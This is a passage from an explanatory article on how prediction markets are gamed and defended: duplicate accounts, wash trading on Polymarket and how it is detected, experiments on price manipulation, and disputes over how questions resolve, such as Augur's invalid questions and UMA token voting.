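| Markets stay open after the answer is public | Creators close them sooner to protect their own money | Smaller, but still there |

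The critic and the trader argued longest about the last row. The critic returned to the site and, within the first ten links, found free mana to be made from day-old news. The trader said such opportunities were usually worth less than a dollar, too little for rich traders to bother with. Both can be right. The critic added that the site's new fees gave ordinary users less reason to correct small errors.

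They also disagreed about duplicate accounts. The trader said that Manifold banned people it caught using them, and that Metaculus had the same problem. The critic thought people had little to gain from duplicate accounts on Metaculus, where forecasting is free and a new account comes with no currency.

Duplicate accounts can exploit Metaculus's Peer score because it compares forecasters with each other. Suppose a forecaster and nine rivals all correctly give an event a 70% chance, so they all have a Peer score of zero. She then opens a duplicate account and uses it to forecast 1%. Her own score rises to +42 if the event happens and falls to −12 if it doesn't. On average, she gains 26 points without changing her own forecast, and in a tournament those points could be worth money.

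Loans are the clearest case of a patch that Manifold later reversed. The January 2026 system let users borrow up to their full net worth, and by April paying members could borrow up to three times their equity (the value of their positions minus their loans). Manifold limited new loans to 10% of equity a day and 5% in any one market. To qualify for loans, a market also had to be public, ranked and at least a day old, with more than ten traders.

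These limits make the trick with two accounts slower. Borrowing one's full equity would take at least twenty markets and ten days. But Manifold still warns that an account can end up with a negative balance, and its owner can still abandon it. A commenter on the January announcement described a larger version, in which someone sends a million mana to a duplicate account, borrows against it there, and sends both the original mana and the loan back. Whether this works depends on how well the limits and moderators catch such transfers.

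The same announcement offered 5% annual interest on open positions, partly to make long-term bets more attractive. One large trader immediately objected that he could put his spare mana in a safe bet and collect about 100,000 mana a year without any further forecasting. Manifold had restricted interest to ranked, actively traded markets, but he thought this restriction would be easy to get around.

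He was right, and Manifold soon withdrew the interest because users were creating fake markets to collect it "more than expected". Manifold had considered paying interest daily in mana but concluded that people could exploit that too. For example, a trader could push up the price in a thin market and earn interest on the inflated value of her shares. Paying interest in extra shares avoids this problem, because those shares are worthless if she is wrong. Paying in shares doesn't help when she created the question herself and already knows the answer.

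### How to trade with yourself

On Polymarket's international exchange, people inflated their trading volume using real money. An account is a wallet, which is an address on a blockchain. During the period researchers have studied, anyone could open as many wallets as they liked without proving their identity, and the exchange charged no trading fees. In April 2023 it began to block wallets from trading with themselves, but a person could get around that rule by trading between two wallets.

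*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers every order-book trade from November 2022 to October 2025. The researchers, mostly from Columbia University, first released the paper in November 2025. The public blockchain showed them which wallets traded with each other, but not who owned them.

One of their examples is a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1% and 1.5% in 2024. Eleven days after the election, a wallet called MAY20 bought 7,291 Yes shares while MAY175 bought the matching No shares. Together they paid $7,291, which they were certain to get back because one side had to win. MAY175 then sold its No shares to a third wallet, MAY176, which sold them back, and the two repeated this. In half an hour, 90 of these trades generated about 656,000 shares of volume from the original stake.

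Then an outsider's order matched with one of theirs, leaving both MAY175 and MAY176 with No shares they had to get rid of. Such interceptions are the main risk in wash trading because they briefly leave the trader with a real bet. They also mean that a search for perfect loops of trades will miss a lot of wash trading.

### Finding the fake trades

Rapid buying and selling is not enough to identify a wash trader, because honest market makers do it all day. The difference is that market makers trade with whoever turns up, while wash traders deal mostly with each other. The method that Sirolly and colleagues developed uses this difference:

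1. Give each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1. This is the fraction of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of its shares before the market resolved.
2. Work out the average score of each wallet's trading partners, giving more weight to those it trades with most. The wallet's new score is halfway between this average and its own starting score.
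3. Repeat the second step until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds on Polymarket's data.
4. In each market, choose a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates a group of high-scoring wallets from everyone else. Flag a trade only if both wallets score at least that much. If more than 10% of the group's trading is with outsiders at every possible threshold, flag nothing in that market.

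In an invented example, wallets A and B belong to the same person and trade 950 shares back and forth. C is an honest day trader who closes every position. C trades 950 shares with D, who keeps some until the market resolves. C also intercepts one of B's orders, for 50 shares.

| Wallet | Starting score | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
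| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

C starts with the same score as the wash traders. In the first round, C's partners have an average score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so C's new score is (1 + 0.05)/2, or about 0.53. A and B keep each other's scores high because only 5% of their trading is with an outsider. With a threshold of, say, 0.9, the method flags only the 950 shares traded between A and B.

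In the Pennsylvania market, the three MAY wallets ended up with scores close to 1 and accounted for 57% of the shares traded. They belonged to a group of 200 wallets with similar names, which together traded more than 116 million shares and lost $57.86.

### How much of the volume was fake

Over the whole period, the method flagged 24% of the 29 billion shares traded on Polymarket. About 14% of the 1.26 million wallets had more than half of their volume flagged. Almost nothing looked suspicious before mid-2024, but the flagged proportion climbed to nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October, just before the data ended.

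The problem was much worse in some categories than others:

| Category | Flagged share of all volume | Flagged share in the worst week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90%, October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95%, March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60%, December 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21%, October 2025 |

A few operators can account for a large part of a category's volume. Sirolly and colleagues traced one network of 1,028 wallets through the payments between them, many of which led back to a single wallet. In one week of October 2024, the network produced 70% of the dollar volume in sports. The elections figure for March 2025 probably partly reflects timing, since there was less genuine election betting to dilute the fake trades after the American vote. Fewer than 10% of all markets had any flagged trades.

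These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. The difference is large for long shots, because $1,000 buys a million shares at a tenth of a cent each. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would become president of Romania, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the volume. Polymarket reported the number of shares with a dollar sign in front, so trading cheap shares was the easiest way to look like a big trader. Fake trades probably made up less than 24% of the money traded, though the study gives no overall dollar figure.

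Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to test the method against. Sirolly and colleagues also chose some of its settings by checking that it flagged wallets that already looked suspicious, so their figure partly reflects their own judgement. The total falls to 18% with a single strict threshold of 0.99 for all markets, and rises to 29% with a threshold of 0.9.

However, most of the flagged trades were probably fake. Among wallets that closed positions, 44% of high-scoring ones typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones, even though the method ignores timing. It also flagged 99.9% of the trades inside the sports network, where payments had independently suggested common ownership. And it flagged few trades before mid-2024, when it would likely have flagged more if it often mistook honest traders for wash traders.

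The method also misses some trades that look fake. One group of 1,816 wallets did 95% of its trading within the group, but its central wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares, so it never closed its position. The method flagged none of the group's trades. In another group of 890 wallets, which passed shares around in triangles, it flagged only 9%.

The method found no wash trading in the three largest markets either, two on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win in 2024 and one on whether Trump would be inaugurated. This conflicts with an earlier estimate by Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm. According to Sirolly and colleagues, *Fortune* reported in October 2024 that the firm considered about a third of the volume on the presidential market likely to be wash trading. No threshold in the three markets met the 10% limit, so the method's estimate was automatically zero, which doesn't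 rule out substantial wash trading mixed in with real bets. Chaos Labs' higher figure is hard to assess because its report was not public.

Fake volume doesn't necessarily make a price wrong. Wash traders usually trade between the existing buying and selling prices, and when they leave a mispriced order, an outsider can take it. Fake volume mostly misleads readers, who tend to trust a heavily traded price more. Polymarket's home page listed markets by their volume over the past day, so wash traders could also draw attention to a question. Sirolly and colleagues recommend looking instead at open interest, the total value of shares people currently hold. Trading the same shares back and forth doesn't increase it.

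### Waiting for a token

The most likely motive is an airdrop, a gift of new cryptocurrency tokens to a platform's existing users. Crypto companies often base the size of each gift on past activity. Polymarket's users had long suspected that an airdrop was coming, and the company confirmed it in October 2025.

The costs fit this explanation. The sports network traded $407 million and lost only $511. The largest group in the study had 109,142 wallets and lost about $64,000, or 59 cents a wallet, so a token grant worth even a few dollars per wallet would have repaid its owner several times over. Someone who only wanted to bet would have little reason to run so many wallets, but the extra wallets would bring in more tokens if Polymarket gave each user a minimum amount or limited how much one wallet could receive.

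This is an inference from behavior. The rise in early October came a few weeks before the company's confirmation, and Polymarket had also introduced a small volume-based reward for parlay creators in September. It is also unclear why wash trading had fallen that spring. Polymarket may have cracked down, or the traders may have learned to avoid detectable patterns.

A trading fee would make the strategy much more expensive. Even a 0.1% fee would have cost the sports network about $407,000 instead of $511. But a fee works only if it exceeds the reward, and an exchange weakens the deterrent if it returns fees to its busiest customers.

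Kalshi started paying people for trading volume in September 2025. It verifies customers' identities, which makes duplicate accounts harder to open, and counts only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents. The 3-cent minimum limits a dollar to 33 shares, compared with 1,000 at a tenth of a cent. Two customers working together could still trade back and forth at 50 cents, but Kalshi would know who they were.

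Sirolly and colleagues advise Polymarket to exclude wash trades from any airdrop calculation, and warn that traders would adapt once they knew which patterns the exchange was looking for. Some traders had already adapted. In one group of 514 wallets, they mixed in a few genuine bets, kept a few shares back each time and sometimes held opposite bets until the result. The researchers' method still caught 94% of the trades within that group, while an older method that looks for closed loops caught 6%.

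## Testing how easily a price can be pushed

Unlike wash traders, who want volume and usually leave the price alone, a manipulator tries to move the price so that people who read it as a probability are misled. She usually loses money on the platform but hopes to gain more elsewhere, for example from donors who think her candidate is ahead. In 2003 the economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that a planned market on events in the Middle East "could be subject to manipulation, particularly if the market has few participants".

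Her loss depends mainly on how much liquidity the market has. Suppose a market uses Manifold's fixed-payout formula and its pool holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, so the price is 50%. She wants readers to see 55%:

1. The product of the two quantities must stay at 1,000,000, and No shares must make up 55% of the pool. The pool therefore has to end up with 1,105.5 No shares and 904.5 Yes shares.
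2. Each unit of currency she spends adds one No share to the pool, so she has to spend 105.5.
3. Her money also creates 105.5 Yes shares, and the pool gives up 95.5 of its own, so she gets 201.

If the true chance is 50%, those 201 shares are worth 100.5 on average, and she expects to lose about 5 units. Anyone who pushes the price back to 50% pays 95.5 for 201 No shares and expects to gain the same 5 units. Bigger pushes cost much more:

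| New price | Amount spent | Yes shares bought | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 70% | 528 | 873 | 91 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Pushing the price 20 points costs about 18 times as much as pushing it 5 points. If the pool were ten times the size, every figure in the last three columns would be ten times as large. When 100 mana was worth a dollar, the five-point push in this example had an expected cost of five cents.

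On an exchange with an order book, the cost of moving the price depends on the offers already in the book. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, buying a single share was enough to raise the price four points, but pushing it above 33% would have cost about $3,370. A manipulator who only needs a screenshot can therefore produce a small change almost for free.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

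The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, thinks manipulators are good for them because a manipulator's expected loss is somebody else's expected profit. If research showing that the true chance in the example is 50% costs 20 units, nobody would pay for it to correct a price of 55%, because the correction earns only 5. Correcting a price of 70% earns 91, so the research is worth doing. Traders who expect manipulators to turn up have more reason to do research, and what they learn will also help them correct honest mistakes.

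*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. They do know the target's average, so they correct for it and it has no effect on the price. For example, if everyone expects a campaign's staff to push their candidate's price up by five points, everyone subtracts five points. Greater uncertainty about the target makes the manipulator's potential mistakes larger, which raises the returns to being informed and can make the price more accurate on average.

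In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator who buys more raises the price once everyone else has decided what to do. But the possibility that she might do so changes what the others decide, and he expects the net effect to be a better price on average. A particular manipulation can still work because, as one reader noted, a manipulator's trade looks the same as an insider's. Traders who can't tell them apart will move part of the way towards both.

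The model makes the strong assumptions that traders don't mind risk, have unlimited budgets, pay nothing to trade, and know how badly the manipulator wants to reach her target. PredictIt's fees and its $850 cap violated two of these. Most Manifold users have small balances, and few will research an obscure question to win five cents. Hanson conceded that the argument was not a guarantee, but thought it justified trying such markets before dismissing them.

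Chen, Gao and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion in another theoretical study. When traders can't tell whether someone has a strong reason outside the market to distort the price, her trades no longer reveal what she knows. The market then loses information even if she has no such motive.

### Tests with students and racehorses

The first laboratory results supported Hanson. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders had an incentive to distort the price, but according to *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006), they could not make it a worse predictor. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who saw only the price and had to forecast the asset's value. Some traders were rewarded according to the outsiders' forecasts, and they tried to push the price. Hanson counts this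 among the experiments in which manipulators did no harm.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found the opposite in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about the price could stop the market from aggregating information and mislead people who relied on it. Porter worked on all three experiments, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in their design. A manipulator who also wants to make a profit has a reason to stop pushing the price, and one with little money eventually runs out.

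Laboratory markets can't show which kind of manipulator is more common. The traders are mostly students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can afford to run only a few markets.

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) tried to move the odds at racetracks. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, which visibly changed the odds, and cancelled them before the race. For each horse he backed, he chose a similar horse with similar odds as a control. His bets drew slightly more money to the horses he had backed, but the net effect was close to zero and could have been chance.

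Cancelling the bets made the experiment cheap, but once Camerer had taken his money out, the odds could stay distorted only if other people had copied him. The experiment therefore tested whether his bets fooled other bettors, which on average they didn't, but not whether bettors would have corrected the odds if he had left the money in. Racetrack bettors also had good reason to doubt that an early bet came from someone with inside information. As Rhode and Strumpf point out, payouts shrink as more people back the same horse, so an informed bettor would wait until the last moment.

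### Election markets

Rhode and Strumpf looked at three election markets. The most dramatic attack was on TradeSports, an online exchange, on October 15, 2004. Shortly after 2:30 pm, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. The exchange said one investor was responsible. A conservative blogger accused the sellers of trying to swing the election to John Kerry, but no one established their motives.

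Within five minutes of the start of the October attack, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its level before the attack. After a 13-point fall on September 13, the same recovery took about 45 minutes from the end of the attack. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October seller would have lost more than 10% of his money if he had bought his shares back immediately.

The October attack did succeed as publicity. It cost about $20,000 and was widely reported, including in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. News stories remain even if other traders correct the price within minutes.

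The second market was the election betting that flourished in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, supposedly kept a betting fund. Rhode and Strumpf searched the newspapers and found 46 accusations of foul play. Nineteen alleged deliberate manipulation, and the rest alleged fake bets or bluffs, in which someone offered a bet at generous odds and withdrew it when another person accepted.

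In presidential races, the price moved almost 3.5 points in the accused party's favor on the day of an alleged manipulation but was back in its earlier range by the second day. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for mayor and governor, the price was still above that range five days after alleged Democratic manipulations. They suspect that the effects lasted longer in local contests.

This method can find only manipulations that somebody noticed. A bettor who moved the price by a believable amount and persuaded everyone that the change was justified would not have appeared in the newspapers. Even so, an earlier paper, *Historical presidential betting markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004), found that the market forecast presidential elections remarkably well despite active attempts to manipulate the odds.

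In the third test, one of the researchers made the manipulative trades himself on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange. The exchange had two contracts on the 2000 presidential election. One paid out if a candidate won the most votes, and the other paid in proportion to the candidate's share of the vote. He traded on 11 occasions, using a digit in the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to support, and spent a total of $3,116, about 2% of the total volume. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false rumor would be hardest to check.

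Half an hour after the experimenter's trades, the price was about 2.5 cents away from its starting point in the first market and 0.3 cents away in the second. On average, half of the effect was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. When he traded in only one market, the other hardly moved, which suggests that people did not mistake his trades for news. The effect lasted longest, about a day, when he traded in both markets at once, as somebody with real information would. The effect of trades in the later half of the campaign also took about a day to disappear, even though the market was bigger by then.

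The evidence from Germany is harder to interpret. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, in *Manipulation in Political Stock Markets*, report signs of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. One clue was an email sent to a mailing list for members of the FDP, a small liberal party. Trading in the party's shares picked up afterwards, but so did trading in every other party's, so the email's effect is unclear. This uncertainty is common with real attacks, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without them.

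### The Intrade trader

Something close to that comparison arose by accident in 2012, when the exchanges Intrade and Betfair offered almost identical bets on the presidential election. For the last few months of the campaign, Barack Obama's price was usually 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair.

For *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2015), Rothschild and Sethi obtained a record of every trade in Intrade's market, with an anonymous number for each of the 6,300 accounts. One trader, whom they call Trader B, made more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win, never bet against him, and lost $6.9 million. He is presumably the subject of the blog post *The Romney Whale* (Sethi, 2013).

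Trader B's behavior on election day was especially odd. In the afternoon, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney shares at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar and to sell more than 35,000 Obama shares at 70 to 71 cents. Most traders withdraw large offers when news is about to arrive, because better-informed people will take them. These offers stayed in place for hours and kept Obama's price at about 70%, while his price on Betfair moved with the results. Between 7:30 and 9 pm, Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding the Intrade price. When he stopped, it jumped to the Betfair level. About an hour later he returned to support Romney at a much lower price, and the Intrade and Betfair prices diverged again.

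Other traders had a strong incentive to bet against him, and many did. But accepting all his offers that evening would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new funds to Intrade at short notice. Betting on both exchanges to profit from the price gap meant depositing money in each and dealing with two currencies. His offers attracted informed traders, as Hanson predicts, but those traders didn't have enough money on Intrade.

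Rothschild and Sethi consider three explanations for the trader's bets on Romney. He may have believed in Romney's chances, but then he could have bet more cheaply on Betfair, unless its rules and costs put him off. He may have been insuring investments that would suffer if Romney won, but this seems unlikely because share prices barely responded when Obama's chances fell during the first debate. Or he may have wanted to keep up the morale, donations and turnout of Romney's supporters. Rothschild and Sethi find this more plausible than financial manipulation but can't prove it.

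The $6.9 million overstates what the distortion cost him, since most of it was an ordinary losing bet. He traded about 2.1 million shares with a $10 payout. If Betfair's prices were right, he overpaid by 50 cents to a dollar per share, so his expected loss was about $1 million to $2 million. Even the full $6.9 million was small compared with the cost of a presidential campaign.

### A randomized test on Manifold

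To measure the effect of pushing a price, a researcher needs many markets and has to choose at random which ones to push. Manifold has thousands of markets, and moving a price there costs very little. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) used 817 of them. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until each price rose five points, bought No shares in the second until each price fell five points, and did nothing in the third. They had registered their plan in advance.

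The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed. Instead, it shrank slowly:

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where a bet could hardly affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. The effect of Yes bets on the price seems to have lasted slightly better than that of No bets, but this difference could easily be chance.

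Rasooly and Rozzi also built a model that helps explain why so much of the push survived. It has 11 traders with 100 units each, whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the same pool of 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares as in the earlier example. An outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, and the traders take turns adjusting their bets. The price goes back only about 40% of the way. The traders are cautious and have limited budgets, so they change their bets only slightly after a small price change, even though the push hasn't fooled any of them. With 61 traders, there is more money available, and 82% of the push disappears.

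If the traders also treat the price as evidence, more of the push survives. In the extreme case in which they simply adopt the market's probability as their own, none of it disappears. A person with another source of information has less need to do this, so Rasooly and Rozzi expected questions that also appeared on Metaculus to be harder to manipulate. They also expected busy markets to recover faster. Here is the gap after a week in different kinds of market:

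| Characteristic | High or present | Low or absent | Chance of so large a difference by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 4% |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 6% |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 7% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 10% |
| Total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 19% |

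All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. Traders had undone 47% of the push in markets with a twin on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others. Only 9% of the markets had a twin, so that estimate is rough. Markets with many traders may also differ from quiet ones in other ways, since Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign popularity at random. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

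The first row suggests that many of the wrong prices may have survived because nobody looked at them. More than half of the markets had no trades in the previous 24 hours. In those markets, traders undid only 19% of the push within a week, compared with 51% in the rest.

### What the sample leaves out

To save money, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which moving the price five points would have cost more than 200 mana, or about $2. At a price near 50%, this rules out any pool with more than about 1,900 shares of each kind. The bets can't have cost more than about $1,100 in total, but the experiment left out the most liquid markets, where traders would have earned the most by correcting the price. The average market in the sample had 27 traders.

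Other exclusions probably made the sample harder to manipulate than Manifold as a whole. The sample left out markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would resolve after 2025, both of which should be easy targets. It also left out markets less than a week old or due to close within a month. The experiment shows that a dollar or two can change the price of a typical small question for at least two months. This applies to many of the questions people consult Manifold about, since artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the sample, with 103 markets. The experiment provides little evidence about how easily someone could move the price of a presidential election market on Polymarket.

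When Manifold introduced cash prizes, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with money. From December 2024 to February 2025 they moved 110 markets by four points, half up and half down. They chose four points instead of five because their paper was already circulating and they worried that a string of five-point bets would look suspicious. The average bet cost $15.72, and they spent $1,729 in all.

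The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders had undone 42% of the push. Manifold closed the cash markets before all of them had completed a seventh day. The recovery looks faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and the cash markets were busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the correction was 43% with cash and 51% with mana, so there is no sign that real money by itself helps a price recover.

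Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they made only one bet in each market. A real manipulator could bet again whenever the price slipped, as Trader B did, or post comments to make the new price seem reasonable.

### Why the studies disagree

Before this experiment, economists generally thought that markets undo manipulation quickly. Sample size explains part of the disagreement. With only 11 markets, the standard error of the 30-day gap on Manifold would have been about 6.5 points, almost as large as the gap itself, so a study the size of the Iowa one could easily have missed an effect that lasted for weeks. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the average price in Iowa returned to its starting point within hours.

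The attention a market gets probably matters more. Thousands of people were following the presidential race in October 2004, and some had the TradeSports page open when the price collapsed. They could also compare the price with polls. Someone who came across a Manifold question on an obscure topic would often have had no information besides the price.

The size of the push matters too. A fall from 54% to 10% without any news is obviously wrong, and anyone who buys at 10% can expect a large profit. But a price pushed from 50% to 55% looks reasonable, and correcting it earns little. The distortion on Intrade was also only 5 to 10 points, and it lasted for months in one of the world's most closely watched markets. The most effective manipulation may therefore be a small one, although nobody has tested this by randomly varying the size of the push.

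It is also unclear how long a push would last in today's largest markets. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a five-point push might last longer there, because it would take more money to reverse and would look more like informed trading. The quick recovery on TradeSports suggests the opposite, though that push was much larger. Rasooly and Rozzi did not try the experiment on a large exchange because of the expense.

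The best-known recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell manipulation from sincere betting. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that $30 million of bets on Donald Trump had moved his price on Polymarket well above what the polls seemed to justify. Many people suspected manipulation. The bettor turned out to be a French trader who thought the polls were underestimating Trump, and he won tens of millions of dollars. His bets looked much like Trader B's, and if Romney had won in 2012, people might now credit Trader B with insight too. One election result doesn't prove that either trader had the probability right.

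Some economists doubt that large markets correct themselves when powerful people take part. In *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, Hanke and Koppl (2026) argue that small traders then spend less effort finding the truth and more guessing what the big trader will do, the reverse of what Hanson predicted. Their article is an opinion piece without trading data, and it mainly concerns people who can influence the event itself, but the same could happen with someone who only has a lot of money.

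### Making manipulation harder

Adding liquidity makes manipulation more expensive and correcting it more profitable. It is less effective against someone like Trader B, who was willing to lose millions. A cap on each person's stake would have stopped him unless he had opened duplicate accounts, but it would also have limited the people betting against him. PredictIt's cap had the same drawback.

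A cheaper defense is to change the number the site displays, for example to the average price over the past 24 hours. The TradeSports attack would hardly have moved that average, since a 44-point drop that lasts five minutes lowers it by about 0.15 points. But the average would be slow to reflect real news, and it would not filter out a small push that lasts for two months.

Some computer scientists have proposed limiting how far a single trade can move the price. In their simulations, the limit reduced the distortion when traders didn't know a manipulator was present, because honest traders usually had time to reveal what they knew before the manipulator finished.

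The Manifold results suggest showing a forecast from another site next to the price in small markets. This is easy to do and gives traders a reason to question a price that has moved without any news. It would work only for questions that another site also forecasts, and only if that forecast is independent. If the other site's users copy the market, a manipulator who pushes the price will eventually move their forecast too.

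## Writing and settling questions

A trader who manipulates a market's price usually loses money on those trades, but one who can change how the question resolves can profit. If she buys Yes shares at 5 cents and brings about a Yes resolution, each share pays her a dollar, regardless of what actually happened.

How a bettor might exploit the settling of a question depends on who or what decides the outcome. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides. That person can bet on it and then choose the answer that pays. The main safeguards are the writer's reputation and moderators, who can step in. This arrangement takes little enough work to handle thousands of small questions, but few people would trust it with a million dollars.

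On Kalshi, Metaculus and Polymarket's American site, staff decide how questions settle. They have more to lose from a wrong answer, so traders mostly complain about how operators interpret or amend their rules. *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute* (Miller, 2026) reports one such complaint. A trader who had bet that MicroStrategy would sell some of its Bitcoin by May 31 said Polymarket then altered the settlement rules, which cost him $500,000. This is only his allegation, but any clarification of a live question can take money from traders who relied on another reading, even as it removes a doubt for future traders.

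### Loopholes in the wording

Traders can exploit a badly written rule even when the judge is honest. Polymarket once ran a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was his account's total at the end of the week minus its total at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. One trader said that somebody tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one person made $30,000 and at least one lost $15,000. Polymarket could have prevented this by counting new tweets as they appeared, but it would have had to monitor the account all week.

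Other rules fail because the writer didn't foresee what would happen. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which ended with two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome in the market to be true. A line saying that joint winners split the payout would have covered this case, but a writer can't list every unusual result, and long rules are harder to read.

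Augur, an early blockchain market where anyone could write a question, had a more serious problem. In its first version, holders of its token reported the outcome. If they judged a yes-or-no question invalid, Yes and No shares each paid half their full value. Scammers profited from this rule by writing invalid questions.

A scammer could write a question about something almost certain to happen and hide a flaw in the details, such as a deadline that makes no sense. Traders who read only the title would price Yes at 95 cents and No at 5, and the scammer would buy No. If the token holders then declared the question invalid, every share would pay 50 cents, including the No shares the scammer bought for 5 cents and the Yes shares others bought for 95.

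The rule also made prices harder to interpret even when no one was exploiting it. If a question has a 20% chance of being invalid, and a 95% chance of resolving Yes if valid, a Yes share is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = $0.86.

Augur's second version let people trade Invalid as a third outcome. In the same example, Yes is now worth 76 cents, No 4 cents and Invalid 20 cents. The scammer's No shares pay nothing if the question is invalid, and other traders can see from the price of Invalid that it might be. Readers can still recover the 95% chance of Yes in a valid question by dividing 76 by 80, the combined price of Yes and No. Honest traders who miss the warning lose more than before, because a Yes share in an invalid question now pays nothing instead of 50 cents.

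The other common remedy is to void a flawed question and return everyone's money. This gives losing traders a reason to find flaws. Someone who paid 60 cents for a share now worth 5 cents gains 55 cents if the operator voids the question. Voiding is also hard on a busy exchange, where many traders who profited will have sold their shares and withdrawn the money. On a site that scores forecasts, voiding a question wastes the work of everyone who got it right.

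### Voting on the answer

Polymarket's international site settles disputed answers by a vote of UMA token holders, a process described in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Whoever proposes an answer puts down a deposit, and other people have between two hours and two days to object. They object to only about 1.5% of proposals. A vote takes another 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

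In practice, the "wrong" answer is the one that loses the vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, points out that voters therefore have an incentive to agree with the majority, whether or not it is right. The truth is usually the obvious answer for voters to converge on, but if a large holder visibly backs a false answer early in the vote, others may be afraid to oppose it.

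In March 2025 this system settled a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The market resolved Yes, although nobody had confirmed a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays an allegation that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the vote. *SoK* puts the threshold for passing at 65%, so if the same threshold applied in March, the holder also needed just over half of the remaining votes. It is unclear whether those voters believed the answer, had bets of their own or followed the largest holder.

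Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". It promised clearer rules but gave no details, according to a CoinDesk report republished by Cryptonewz (2025). Clearer rules should reduce disputes, but they don't change who holds the votes. By October 2025, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that low turnout also lets a small group decide.

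UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But an attack costs only the fall in the tokens' value, because a large holder already has them and a buyer can sell them afterwards. If an attack does lower the price, the next one becomes cheaper.

An operator could let its own staff settle disputes. This is faster and makes the company responsible for mistakes, but traders then have to trust the company. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* suggests having language models apply the written rules first and leaving ambiguous cases to people. This might save time on routine disputes, but the hard ones would still go to the same voters.

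### Threatening a reporter

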